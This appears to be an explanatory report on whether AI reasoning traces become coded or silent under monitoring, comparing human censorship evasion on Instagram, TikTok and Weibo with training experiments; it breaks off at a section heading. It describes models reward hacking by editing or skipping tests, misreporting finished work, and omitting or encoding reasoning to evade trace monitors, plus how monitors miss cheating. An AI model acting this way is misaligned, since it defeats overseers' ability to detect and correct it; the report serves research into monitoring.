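# Whether AI Models' Reasoning Traces Become Coded When They Are Monitored: Evidence from Human Censorship and from Training Experiments

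## Reasoning traces, the monitors that read them, and the ways a trace can become unreadable

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text that an AI model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. These models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of human writing to predict the next word or word fragment, and write text one prediction at a time. Developers now train the most capable of them to write at length before they answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace may run to pages of calculation, false starts and corrections.

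Developers read reasoning traces because a model's output often shows little about how the model reached it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls this the "black box" problem and presents traces as a partial remedy. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or deliberately spoil a task often write down the plan first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites traces containing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and calls such traces a fragile opportunity for safety. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading traces can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs.

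People have often changed their wording when they knew a moderator or censor would read it. Whether AI models' reasoning traces change in a similar way depends on how monitors work and how training shapes what a model writes.

### How a monitor works

A monitor is a person, a word filter or a second AI model that checks a model's trace, actions or outputs for signs of misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the typical arrangement as one advanced AI agent reviewing another's actions and reasoning text, alongside ordinary network security. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the AI-testing non-profit METR, notes that companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment. When a monitor flags something, the surrounding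 system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, to repair a function that rounds prices. Forty automatic tests compare the function's results with a stored file of correct answers. The agent works on the function until thirty-eight tests pass. It then writes in its trace, "I can change the stored answers so that the last two match." It changes the stored answers, all forty tests pass, and it reports that the job is done.

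A check of the test results alone finds nothing wrong. A monitor that reads the agent's actions finds an edit to the answer file, but the edit is ambiguous because honest programmers also change such files to correct outdated answers. The trace removes the ambiguity. A second model told to rate how suspicious each run is from 1 to 10 might give this one a 9 and pass it to an engineer. A word filter for "cheat", "hack" and "bypass" would miss it because the agent used none of those words.

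Real monitors raise false alarms and also miss cheating. UK AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating attempts that staff had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. The institute still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. In one case, a configuration error had made a cyber-security test impossible to solve, and the model cheated so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

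Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence available to it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions, outputs and anything else an overseer can examine as evidence, so a model with a poor trace may still be fairly monitorable. Monitorability also depends heavily on the monitor, because a word filter can miss what is plain to an engineer reading the same trace. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the trace matches the computation that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can interpret that computation well enough to make the comparison. Monitoring can work without a fully faithful trace. For example, an overseer would still catch the coding agent if its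 trace gave a muddled account of the rounding but mentioned the stored answers.

### How training changes the wording of a trace

Models first learn to write from human text, so their traces start out in ordinary language. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward. The training program then makes the text of attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the text of the others less likely. This cycle repeats over many tasks. The adjustment covers the whole attempt, including the trace, even when the grader looked only at the final answer, and nothing in the procedure rewards clear writing. A habit of double-checking arithmetic spreads because attempts that contain it succeed more often, and an odd turn of phrase in those attempts can spread with it.

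Training rewards cheating that the grader misses. If the rounding task came up in training and the reward depended on the tests, the agent would earn the full reward by editing the answer file. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

Suppose the developer finds out, adds a trace monitor to the grader, and takes away one point whenever the monitor flags a trace. Four attempts at the task might then score like this:

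| Attempt | Reward for passing the tests | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair, two tests still fail | 0 | 0 |
| Edits the stored answers, trace states the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the stored answers, trace leaves it out | 1 | 1 |
| Honest repair, all tests pass | 1 | 1 |

The average after the penalty is 0.5. Training makes the open cheat less likely and reinforces the honest success and the silent cheat equally each time they occur, so the outcome depends on how often the model produces each. If the model can easily make an honest repair, the penalty may work as the developer hoped. But if honest repairs succeed once in a hundred attempts and silent cheats occur once in ten, silent cheating gets ten times the reinforcement. The model then keeps editing the answers but stops mentioning it in the trace.

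A model can learn to do this without intending to deceive. The penalty depends on the trace's wording, and on a hard task the model is more likely to find a change of wording by chance than a change of behaviour. However, RL can strengthen only wording that the model already produces occasionally. Baker and colleagues (2025) saw both kinds of change in an experiment at OpenAI. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) summarises their finding that training against a trace monitor suppressed some of the unwanted behaviour but could also lead models to suppress the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

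### Five forms of unreadable trace

One way a model can defeat a monitor is to leave the sentence out of its trace. Discussions often fail to distinguish this from four other ways, but the differences affect what an overseer can do about each.

Omission means that a consideration shapes what the model does but is missing from the trace. The coding agent writes, "Rounding fixed, running the tests again," and edits the answer file anyway. Omission can occur without any training to hide things. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compares an ordinary open model with a version that researchers trained further for study. The trained version was harder to monitor on several sets of tasks, even without instructions to conceal anything and even when traces of similar length were compared. Transcripts suggest that it carried out side tasks without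 mentioning them. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways such a trace can arise. In internalised reasoning, the model does the work in its internal computation, and the written words contribute nothing. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on the answer at or near the start and then writes out steps that lead to it.

A trace can mention an action in words too vague or euphemistic to show what the action is, as in "I'll sort out the last two tests." The sentence is ordinary English, and an honest agent could have written it.

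Substitution replaces one term with another. If "water" had come to mean changing stored answers, the agent might write, "I'll water the last two tests." Word filters are especially vulnerable to this because they only check the trace against a list of forbidden strings. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes a model that was penalized for using listed strings and learned to encode its reasoning to avoid the penalty, while still using the trace to do the task.

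Compressed shorthand leaves out whatever the model doesn't need, as in "38/40, 2 left, ans file upd, ok." It can develop without any monitoring, because long traces cost money to produce and developers therefore have reason to penalise length. Schulz warns that if compression became extreme, people could no longer reconstruct what a trace means.

The fifth form is steganographic reasoning, which *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) defines as using the written text to reason about one topic while making it look like reasoning about another. According to the paper, nobody has yet observed it in a production model.

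Substitution, shorthand and hidden reasoning are encodings, because the reasoning is still in the text and a reader with the right key could recover it. Omission is silence, and vague wording is closer to silence than to encoding, since a phrase like "I'll sort out the last two tests" contains nothing to decode. But if the model uses the same vague phrase for the same act every time, the phrase becomes an encoding, because a reader who has seen enough cases can learn what it means.

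Emmons and colleagues built a measure that draws nearly the same distinction. An AI grader scores each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the text, and again for coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning that the answer required. A trace in cipher can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if an expert who deciphers it finds every step. To check the grader, the researchers deliberately damaged good traces. Using ciphers and invented languages sharply lowered legibility, while deleting paragraphs lowered coverage but often left the remaining text just as legible. This damage was artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know all the ways traces go wrong in use. The measure would probably misclassify hidden reasoning as omitted reasoning, because a reader who missed the hidden layer would see clear prose with steps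 missing.

An overseer can use a stronger monitor to read an encoded trace, or try to translate it. Neither helps when the model leaves its reasoning out of the trace, so the overseer then has to rely on the model's actions or its internal computation.

### Four sources of change

The penalty in the worked example applied to the trace itself. Developers might impose such a penalty because it can improve performance and clean up traces that users will see, and it may spare a company embarrassing text in a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum advises its industry, all else being equal, not to train traces to "look nice". A milder pressure of the same kind can arise without a penalty. Schulz argues that if developers use a monitor to find and repair faults in each generation of models, the faults that survive into the next will tend to be those the monitor missed.

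Penalizing a model's outputs can change its reasoning trace even if the trace is never scored. For example, a developer might penalize any final report that mentions tampering with tests. The same network writes the report and the trace, so what it learns about one can carry over to the other. Reports that mention tampering also tend to follow traces that mention it, so training that discourages such reports discourages those traces too. Schulz considers it unclear whether this spillover could make the trace encoded rather than just remove a topic from it.

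A model that knows it is monitored could change its trace even if its rewards stay the same. It might learn that it is monitored from its instructions or its training. The effect of this knowledge depends on CoT controllability, how well a model can change the wording or content of its trace when instructed to. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models did somewhat better, but controllability fell quickly with more training after the initial phase and with longer thinking.

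The last group of causes comes from ordinary training without a monitor, and includes length penalties and any drift in vocabulary under RL that scores only answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) adds causes from other stages. Models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can solve more without writing down any reasoning. RL and training on text generated by other models can raise controllability. The RL result seems to conflict with the March finding, and is evidence against treating low controllability as a fixed property of reasoning models. OpenAI calls controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable.

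Experimenters can study some of these causes separately. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report on three models whose traces had become less monitorable for different reasons: compression, training against a monitor, and further training on synthetic documents. Outside the laboratory, the causes occur together. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in UK AISI's pre-release tests of models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Such a trend could come from any of the four causes or from several at once.

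### Three views

The question is whether monitoring itself makes reasoning traces unreadable to monitors, as moderation and censorship have pushed human communities into coded language. One view is that a model that loses reward for what its trace reveals will learn to reveal less while behaving as before. A second view is that hard reasoning has to stay readable, because a model cannot carry out a long series of steps without writing them down, and it writes in the language it learned from people. A third view is that traces grow opaque whether or not anyone monitors them, as a side effect of making models more capable and making their reasoning use less compute.

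## How moderated and censored communities changed their language

The idea that monitoring produces coded language comes from observing people. When a platform bans a word, researchers can measure how its users' writing changes after the ban, or compare it with writing on a platform that banned nothing. Studies of Instagram, TikTok and Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site similar to Twitter, all found that people changed their wording to get past moderation. The changes depended on whether a word filter or a person was checking the posts, and on who else had to understand the posts.

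### A hashtag ban on Instagram

In April 2012 Instagram restricted a group of hashtags that people used to share posts promoting eating disorders. People could still post with the banned hashtags, but searches for them stopped returning results. Some other hashtags stayed searchable, with a warning about graphic content and links to sources of help. Members mainly lost a way to find one another, which they could get back by settling on a new spelling.

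Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied how Instagram members responded, using about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises their paper. The researchers could not search for many of the banned labels, and a later study of the same posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), explains how they collected the posts instead. They started with nine related labels that Instagram had not restricted, collected posts under them for 30 days, and used the other labels on those posts to widen the search until they had 6.5 million posts. Among the most popular labels, they found 17 that Instagram had banned or put behind a warning. They then identified 672 altered spellings of those 17 and checked them by hand.

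After the ban, members "pretty much stopped using the banned terms", in Chancellor's words, and switched to respellings. Each restricted label had about 40 variants on average, and one had 107. Posts under the variants drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts under the original labels. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, attributed this to search, because looking for a label now brought up dozens of similar ones instead of only that label. Posts under the variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

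The evidence that members changed their spelling is stronger than the evidence that the ban made things worse, though Georgia Tech presented these results as proof that it had. Casual members may have left once the familiar labels stopped working, leaving the variants to the most committed members, whose posts might have been darker and better liked anyway. Stewart and colleagues later compared posts by the same member, so that popular members could not skew the result. Heavily altered spellings were associated with slightly more likes, but using a variant otherwise made no measurable difference, and comments did not rise. Their model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in likes.

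Chancellor suggested keeping the labels searchable and adding links on the results page to organisations that offer help. Members would then have had little reason to respell the labels.

### Newcomers and heavier respelling

The variants multiplied and moved further from the original spellings. Stewart and colleagues measured that distance by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one spelling into another. Their paper's title includes "anarexia", which is one change from "anorexia", and "anarexyia", which is two.

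Variants as a whole became more common over the four years, and the growth came from the heavily altered ones. When the researchers allowed for how long each member had been posting, they found that spellings one change away became slightly rarer. The odds that a post contained a spelling four changes away rose by about 4% a week, which compounds to a roughly eightfold increase in a year.

However, edit distance is a crude measure of disguise. One of the most common "variants" at a distance of one was "bulimic", an ordinary English word. Several of the most common at distances of three and four were old labels with digits added to the end or a letter repeated. Adding "123" to a word counts as three changes but leaves it just as easy for a person to read. So the trend shows that members moved away from the strings on Instagram's list, but not that their labels became harder for people to understand.

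The eating-disorder community's language changed because its membership kept turning over. Members used the most altered spellings in their first weeks and then drifted back towards standard ones, while the next wave of newcomers altered spellings even more. Members who stayed for at least ten weeks were about 4% more likely to use a variant than those who left sooner. Earlier research on beer forums found, by contrast, that newcomers picked up the current slang and kept it long after it went out of fashion.

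To check whether the ban was responsible, the researchers compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted these hashtags. They collected 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained one of the original labels or a known variant. Of these, 15% had a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. After the ban, variant use rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. The variants on Twitter were also simpler. Of the 608 tweets with a variant, only 23 had one that differed from the original by more than one change. Those 23 tweets averaged 70 characters, so Twitter's 140-character limit does not explain the simpler spellings.

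This is good evidence that the ban increased respelling, but the ban does not account for all the respelling on Instagram. The two platforms differ by 37 points, nearly three times the rise after the ban, so Instagram's users were probably already writing these labels in more ways than Twitter's. The comparison may also understate respelling on Twitter, because the researchers built their list of variants from Instagram posts and would have missed spellings used only on Twitter.

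Some of the respelling may have had little to do with moderators. Online communities have long used odd spelling to tell insiders from beginners, as in "leetspeak", which swaps letters for digits. Stewart and colleagues offer three explanations for the newcomers' behaviour. New members may have used extreme spellings to prove that they belonged, or coined a spelling to claim it as their own. Or they may have been former members who returned under new names, with more cautious spelling, after Instagram closed their old accounts. Only in that last case would they have been reacting directly to moderation. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart because Instagram's data did not show when a person had joined the site.

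Some combination of these explanations seems likely. A word list gives people a reason to make the smallest change that gets past it, and changing one letter was enough to get past Instagram's. The list alone therefore does not explain why later spellings differed from the original words by three and four characters, unless Instagram was adding the closer variants to the list as they appeared. A wish to stand out or fit in would explain the larger changes even if Instagram did nothing more.

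### Guessing at a filter on TikTok

Instagram's users could find out which labels no longer worked by searching for them. On TikTok, a video-sharing platform that relies heavily on automated moderation, users do not know which words trigger it. PBS's *Is social media censorship unaliving language*, a video from the American public broadcaster, notes that TikTok publishes no official list of banned words, so creators guess and share their guesses. The result is algospeak, the altered or substitute words that social media users adopt to avoid automated moderation.

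In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), the linguists Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett describe how TikTok creators make substitutes by manipulating sound, word structure, meaning, spelling and gesture. Creators do this most often with words about race, gender and sex. *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a University of Illinois interview with Calhoun, includes the examples of "ghey" for "gay" and a picture of corn for "porn", which rhymes with it. PBS adds "panini" for "pandemic", which keeps little of the original word except its rhythm.

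One workaround can also produce another. Some users wrote "lesbian" as "le$bian", which text-to-speech software pronounced "le dollar bean". People then started using "le dollar bean" as a phrase. Someone who didn't know this history would have trouble understanding it, even though nobody designed it as a code.

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, asked creators why they write this way. The researchers listed 70 well-known algospeak terms in June 2022, searched TikTok for videos that used them, and interviewed 19 of the videos' creators. The interviewees were aged 19 to 32 and had between 14,000 and 554,100 followers. Fifteen lived in the United States, two in Britain and two in Canada.

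Most of the 19 creators had received at least one notice that a video broke TikTok's rules, for reasons such as harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. According to the researchers, all of these videos were harmless. The creators chose their substitutions in direct response to the notices. A queer creator who used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense had videos removed as hate speech and began replacing part of the word with a picture. A creator who reviewed books used a symbol in place of "murder" when discussing the plots of novels. A sex educator used a picture of a peach.

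Many of the creators had worked out theories of how the filter operated by trial and error. They thought it checked written text more closely than speech and did not account for context. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok took down a video with the word "harassment" written on it, as though the video itself were harassment. Another said that a video on LGBTQ+ issues reached other users only on the eleventh attempt, after much rewording.

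Many also believed that the filter was starting to catch their substitutes. Respellings with digits or symbols seemed to stop working first, while new words such as "unalive" lasted longer. When written substitutes began to fail, some creators switched to pictures, hand gestures or whispering. Their accounts are consistent, and they describe the escalation one would expect if TikTok kept updating the filter.

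This account still comes from people who could not see the filter. The researchers recruited them because they used algospeak, so they probably believed it worked, and nobody posted matched videos with and without the altered words. A creator whose video does badly cannot easily tell whether TikTok hid it or viewers were not interested. A few of the 19 themselves doubted that TikTok secretly restricts videos, and one described algospeak as a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Several others disliked having to use it. A sex educator complained of spending more time dodging moderation than making helpful videos.

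People who are unsure what a filter blocks avoid more than it covers. *Among the New Words*, a column on recent vocabulary in the journal *American Speech*, describes users avoiding any mention of violence, race, mental health or queer issues "just in case". Calhoun and Fawcett found that substitution had spread to videos that ran little risk of removal, where creators used it to joke, make social commentary or signal their politics. In 2025, NPR's *From gr*pists to nip nops, how self-censorship shapes the language of TikTok* reported that some people still used the substitutes to get past "what they think are algorithm blocks", and some treated the practice as a game.

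Agyo (2026) similarly concludes that moderation encourages new wording, based on about 400 posts on Twitter, TikTok, Facebook and Reddit between 2020 and 2024. Agyo chose the posts by hand for their relevance, so they illustrate the practice but cannot show how common it is or what caused it.

The TikTok studies therefore support a narrower claim than the Instagram ones. They have no before-and-after count or comparison platform, and they cannot show how well any substitution works. But they show that people change their wording based on what they believe about a monitor, even when the monitor might have done nothing. Once enough people do this, people start using the new words for other reasons too, and it becomes hard to tell which are still related to moderation.

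### Filters and human censors in China

Chinese censorship employs large numbers of people who read and understand posts, and such readers play a smaller part in the accounts from Instagram and TikTok. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) describes three layers of censorship. The "Great Firewall" blocks entire foreign websites. Keyword filters stop users from posting text that contains banned words. Censors then read the posts that get through and delete those they object to. The companies that run the sites do much of this work, and some employ as many as 1,000 censors each.

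Writers have found many ways past the keyword filters. Many Chinese characters sound or look alike, so an innocent word can often stand in for a banned one. The best-known case is "river crab", which sounds almost the same as the word for "harmonious" in the official slogan "harmonious society". Internet users were already using "harmonise" as slang for "censor", and "river crab" became a way to protest against censorship.

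King and colleagues write that "hand censoring", in which people read the posts, "cannot be evaded by clever phrasing". They give this as a reason for studying human censors but do not test it. Evidence from Weibo suggests that the claim needs some qualification.

Zhu, Phipps and colleagues measured how quickly Weibo deleted posts in *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013). They started with 25 users who wrote about sensitive subjects, then added people whom those users often reposted and whose own posts tended to disappear, for a total of 3,567 accounts. From July to September 2012, they checked each account about once a minute and collected 2.38 million posts. One of Weibo's error messages appeared only when the site itself had removed a post, which helped them distinguish censorship from ordinary deletion.

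Weibo made almost 30% of the deletions within half an hour of posting and about 90% within a day. Deleted posts most often lasted between five and ten minutes, though a few lasted a month or more. These figures describe users whom Weibo was already inclined to censor, so they would be misleading as averages for the site. They may also slightly overstate how quickly the censors worked, because the researchers tracked only each user's 50 most recent posts and would have missed later deletions of older ones.

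Weibo could not work that fast by having people read every post. It received about 70,000 posts a minute, so if a fast reader gets through 50 a minute, reading them all would take 1,400 people at any one time, or 4,200 in three shifts. Zhu and colleagues concluded that Weibo must automate much of the work. In their own tests, its keyword filters blocked some posts outright. They held others for manual checking while the user saw a message about a technical delay, which in one case lasted more than five hours. They hid a third group from everyone except the user who posted them, who saw them as normal and so had no way of learning that a word had triggered the filter.

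New coinages usually survived for a time. For over three weeks, for example, Weibo deleted no more than six posts a day containing a mocking respelling of "Celestial Empire", a name for China. Then, on 22 August, it removed 14 within a few minutes, including some that were several weeks old. The researchers inferred that a censor had noticed the expression and ordered a search for it. On another occasion, Weibo removed 44 posts containing the phrase "37 people" between 3.25 and 3.30 am. The posts came from different users, were two to five days old and shared no picture or parent post, so a keyword search is the only plausible explanation.

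The censors seem to have given low priority to a new word that two friends used between themselves. When a word spread, they deleted it from both new and old posts. A new word therefore works for only a limited time, which is probably shorter the more people understand it. But Zhu and colleagues saw no sign in 2012 of an arms race between increasingly elaborate disguises and improving detection.

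Altered wording also matters less if censors pay little attention to wording. King and colleagues collected 3.67 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and later checked which had been deleted. They selected about 127,000 of the posts at random for closer analysis. Posts were more likely to be deleted if they were connected with collective action, meaning events such as protests that might bring people together outside the government's control. During such events, censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. Harsh criticism of the government did not make a post more likely to be deleted.

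King, Pan and Roberts (2014) then tested the finding by experiment in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. They opened accounts on many sites, submitted different texts at random and recorded which ones the censors removed. They also set up their own social media site, which gave them access to censorship software and to the support staff who helped site owners use it. King's summary in *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* gives the same result as before. Sites routinely published criticism but were much more likely to censor posts that could stir collective action.

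The Weibo data do not fit this perfectly. Zhu and colleagues list several complaints about the government among the main topics of deleted posts. But Weibo took between 6 and 45 hours to start deleting those in large numbers, whereas it began within about three hours on most days when the main topic was the Beijing floods or a protest in the city of Qidong. The researchers were following people with a history of deleted posts, and Weibo may have treated those users more strictly than others. Under either explanation, deletion depended a good deal on a post's subject and author, and users could not change either by spelling words differently.

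Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, measured how much altered wording affected censorship when human censors were involved. They took 608 posts that Weibo had already censored and made a second version of each, replacing the sensitive keywords with sound-alike characters. They submitted both versions from 12 new accounts and tracked the posts for 48 hours.

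| What happened | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Weibo deleted the individual post | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared in another way, such as account closure | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

The altered posts were somewhat more likely than the originals to become visible, as one would expect if the keyword filter missed them. Among posts that Weibo deleted individually, the altered ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. After 48 hours, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many posts Weibo had censored.

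The threefold difference in lifetime, the study's best-known result, leaves out every post that disappeared when Weibo closed or froze an account, and those were most of the originals that disappeared. The average of 1.3 hours comes from just 31 posts. Weibo shut down six of the 12 accounts, and each closure removed several posts at once, so the figures in the table are less certain than they look. More than half of the originals survived, although Weibo had censored all of them before. The researchers suggest that the censors were lenient because the new accounts had no followers and many of the topics were out of date. Posts on more recent topics were more likely to disappear.

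Even with these reservations, the outcome agrees with what Zhu and colleagues saw. Using different characters got some posts past the filter and kept them up a few hours longer. Human reviewers then found them and took them down about as often as other posts. A few hours can matter on a site where posts spread by reposting, so the disguise was of some use.

### The limits on disguise and on blocking

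A person who disguises a word usually wants somebody to understand it, which limits how far the disguise can go. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues tested whether readers could still understand posts after some words were replaced with others that sounded similar. They showed 608 altered posts to 22 native Chinese speakers, with three people reading each post. The readers knew about the substitutions. For 605 of the posts, most of the readers reported no difficulty in understanding the content.

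Readers did less well when the researchers asked for details. They identified every replaced word in only 34% of readings and recovered every original word in 30%. Evidently they got the gist from the rest of the post and their knowledge of the news. Two of the three posts that confused most of their readers were about events of 2013, nearly two years earlier, which people had presumably forgotten. A disguised word that is hard to decode by itself can therefore still get the meaning across, as long as the reader knows what the conversation is about.

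Writers who address a broad audience have less freedom to disguise their words. Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, works in 32 languages and often covers drugs and terrorism, and TikTok's filters sometimes flag its videos almost at once. Erika Marzano, who manages audience development there, explains in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs* that the broadcaster puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words but avoids euphemisms, because these belong to a particular language, culture or group. An asterisk may fool a filter while leaving the word recognizable to any reader. A euphemism such as "corn" (for "porn") hides more, but people who haven't learned it won't understand it.

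A censor who reads as well as the intended audience can usually understand whatever that audience understands, but doing so at scale without removing innocent posts is difficult. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated how many innocent posts Weibo would block if it blocked every sound-alike in their study. For each of 422 censored keywords, the substitutes matched an average of 5,510 posts in a sample of 11.7 million uncensored ones. Weibo was carrying about 100 million posts a day, so blocking the substitutes for one keyword would remove an average of about 47,000 innocent posts daily. Blocking them for all the keywords would remove nearly 20 million, about a fifth of daily posts. This total counts a post twice if it matches substitutes for two different keywords, so the true share would be lower, but still very large.

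The alternative is to have people check the matches. At 50 posts a minute, checking one day's 47,000 matches for a single keyword takes more than 15 hours. Checking all 422 keywords would take about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. King and colleagues estimate that the largest sites employed about 1,000 censors in total. Weibo could perhaps have paid for this, but dealing with this one kind of disguise would have nearly doubled the workforce of even a very large censorship department.

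Commercial platforms have reason to avoid such mistakes. Zhu and colleagues argue that Weibo had to satisfy the government without annoying its users, who might leave for a competitor if harmless posts kept vanishing. That would explain why Weibo tolerated a new coinage until it spread. Creators on TikTok complained of the opposite error, a filter that removed harmless videos because of single words. Platforms have to choose between missing disguised posts and deleting innocent ones, and a word list makes that choice harder because each new variant on it may also be a word that people need for something else.

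Rewording a post does not protect the writer when the risk doesn't depend on the words used. Fu, Chan and Chau (2013), in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, concluded that China's rules requiring microbloggers to register under their real names might have stopped some of them from writing about social and political subjects. Falling silent in this way, rather than inventing a code, is the human equivalent of omission in a reasoning trace. Weibo also silenced writers directly, closing more than 300 of the accounts that Zhu and colleagues were following in about two months.

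Nobody knows how common this silence is compared with coded wording, and these studies' methods are not suited to finding out. Researchers who search for altered hashtags or recruit users of algospeak find people who kept talking, while people who dropped a subject altogether leave nothing to search for. The human studies are therefore much better evidence of how people disguise what they say than of how often they do so instead of staying silent.

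## The view that penalising a trace teaches a model to hide

A developer who finds "Let's hack" in a model's trace could penalise the model for writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the main argument against this in 2022, before today's reasoning models existed. He argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts favours better thoughts, but also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls that by 2023 people at the company were predicting that a model trained not to write bad thoughts would still have them, but in disguise.

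The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and turns the argument into a rule that developers should train a model only on its output, not on what they find by studying how it produced that output, for example by reading the trace. He argues that if they train on those findings, the model learns to defeat the technique they used, and they lose their means of knowing when it misbehaves.

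The argument depends on how hard each way of avoiding the penalty is. On a hard task like the coding agent's, changing a sentence in the trace can be much easier than finding an honest solution. Mowshowitz thinks that not cheating is often easier to discover at first than fooling a monitor, but that with much more training the model learns to fool the monitor because doing so earns more reward.

### A trace monitor inside the reward

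The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They began by measuring how well a monitor works when its verdict does not affect the reward. They monitored OpenAI's most advanced model of the time as it trained on programming tasks, each of which required it to add features to a codebase so that all the tests passed.

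During training the model found two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests. Once the researchers knew about these shortcuts, they could count them reliably with a simple text search and compare the monitors' results with that count. Each monitor was an ordinary chat model with written instructions to look for cheating.

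| Monitor | What it read | Caught: early exit | Caught: skipped tests | Average | Flags that matched either shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and trace | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Adding the trace cut the share of missed cheating from 40% to 5%. The last column understates the monitors' accuracy, because they were looking for any kind of cheating and some of the other flags were probably correct. GPT-4o-mini did badly even with the trace, perhaps because it had trouble following long instructions. In the two published misses by GPT-4o, the monitor identified the shortcut but judged it acceptable. In one, the agent had also written some working code, and the monitor judged the whole solution to be sound.

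Baker and colleagues also explain why an agent would write down a plan to cheat without being asked. Training favours traces that make a rewarded answer more likely. Once the agent has written that it will skip some tests, it is more likely to write code that skips them than code that fixes the problem. To avoid a penalty for writing down the plan and still cheat, the model has to learn to cheat after a trace that doesn't lead up to it.

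The researchers then tested whether a model would learn this. They gave a less advanced model tasks on which it could easily cheat by editing the tests, against its instructions. A run counted as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This count missed other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program. When only the test results affected the reward, the model cheated more as training went on. By halfway through, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the trace was catching almost every case.

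In the next version, the agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. This agent produced more honest solutions than the first one throughout training, and it cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. The researchers plot the rate of undetected cheating over time but give no single figure for it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

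In one of this agent's traces, included in the summary, the agent considers several possible causes of a failing test and seems to settle on a repair. In the last line, it proposes to change the program, "or test adapted to behavior". It then removes the failing check from the test. The last line of the trace is vague but not coded, and a monitor that saw the edit could easily have spotted the cheat. The monitor in this experiment could not see edits because the researchers wanted to study the trace by itself.

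This result is therefore evidence of omission and vague wording. As Schulz and colleagues point out, nobody has shown that the agent used its blander traces to work out the cheat. Emptying a test takes little planning, so the agent probably didn't need to write anything about it. Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder to carry out without writing about it.

### The same monitor as a filter

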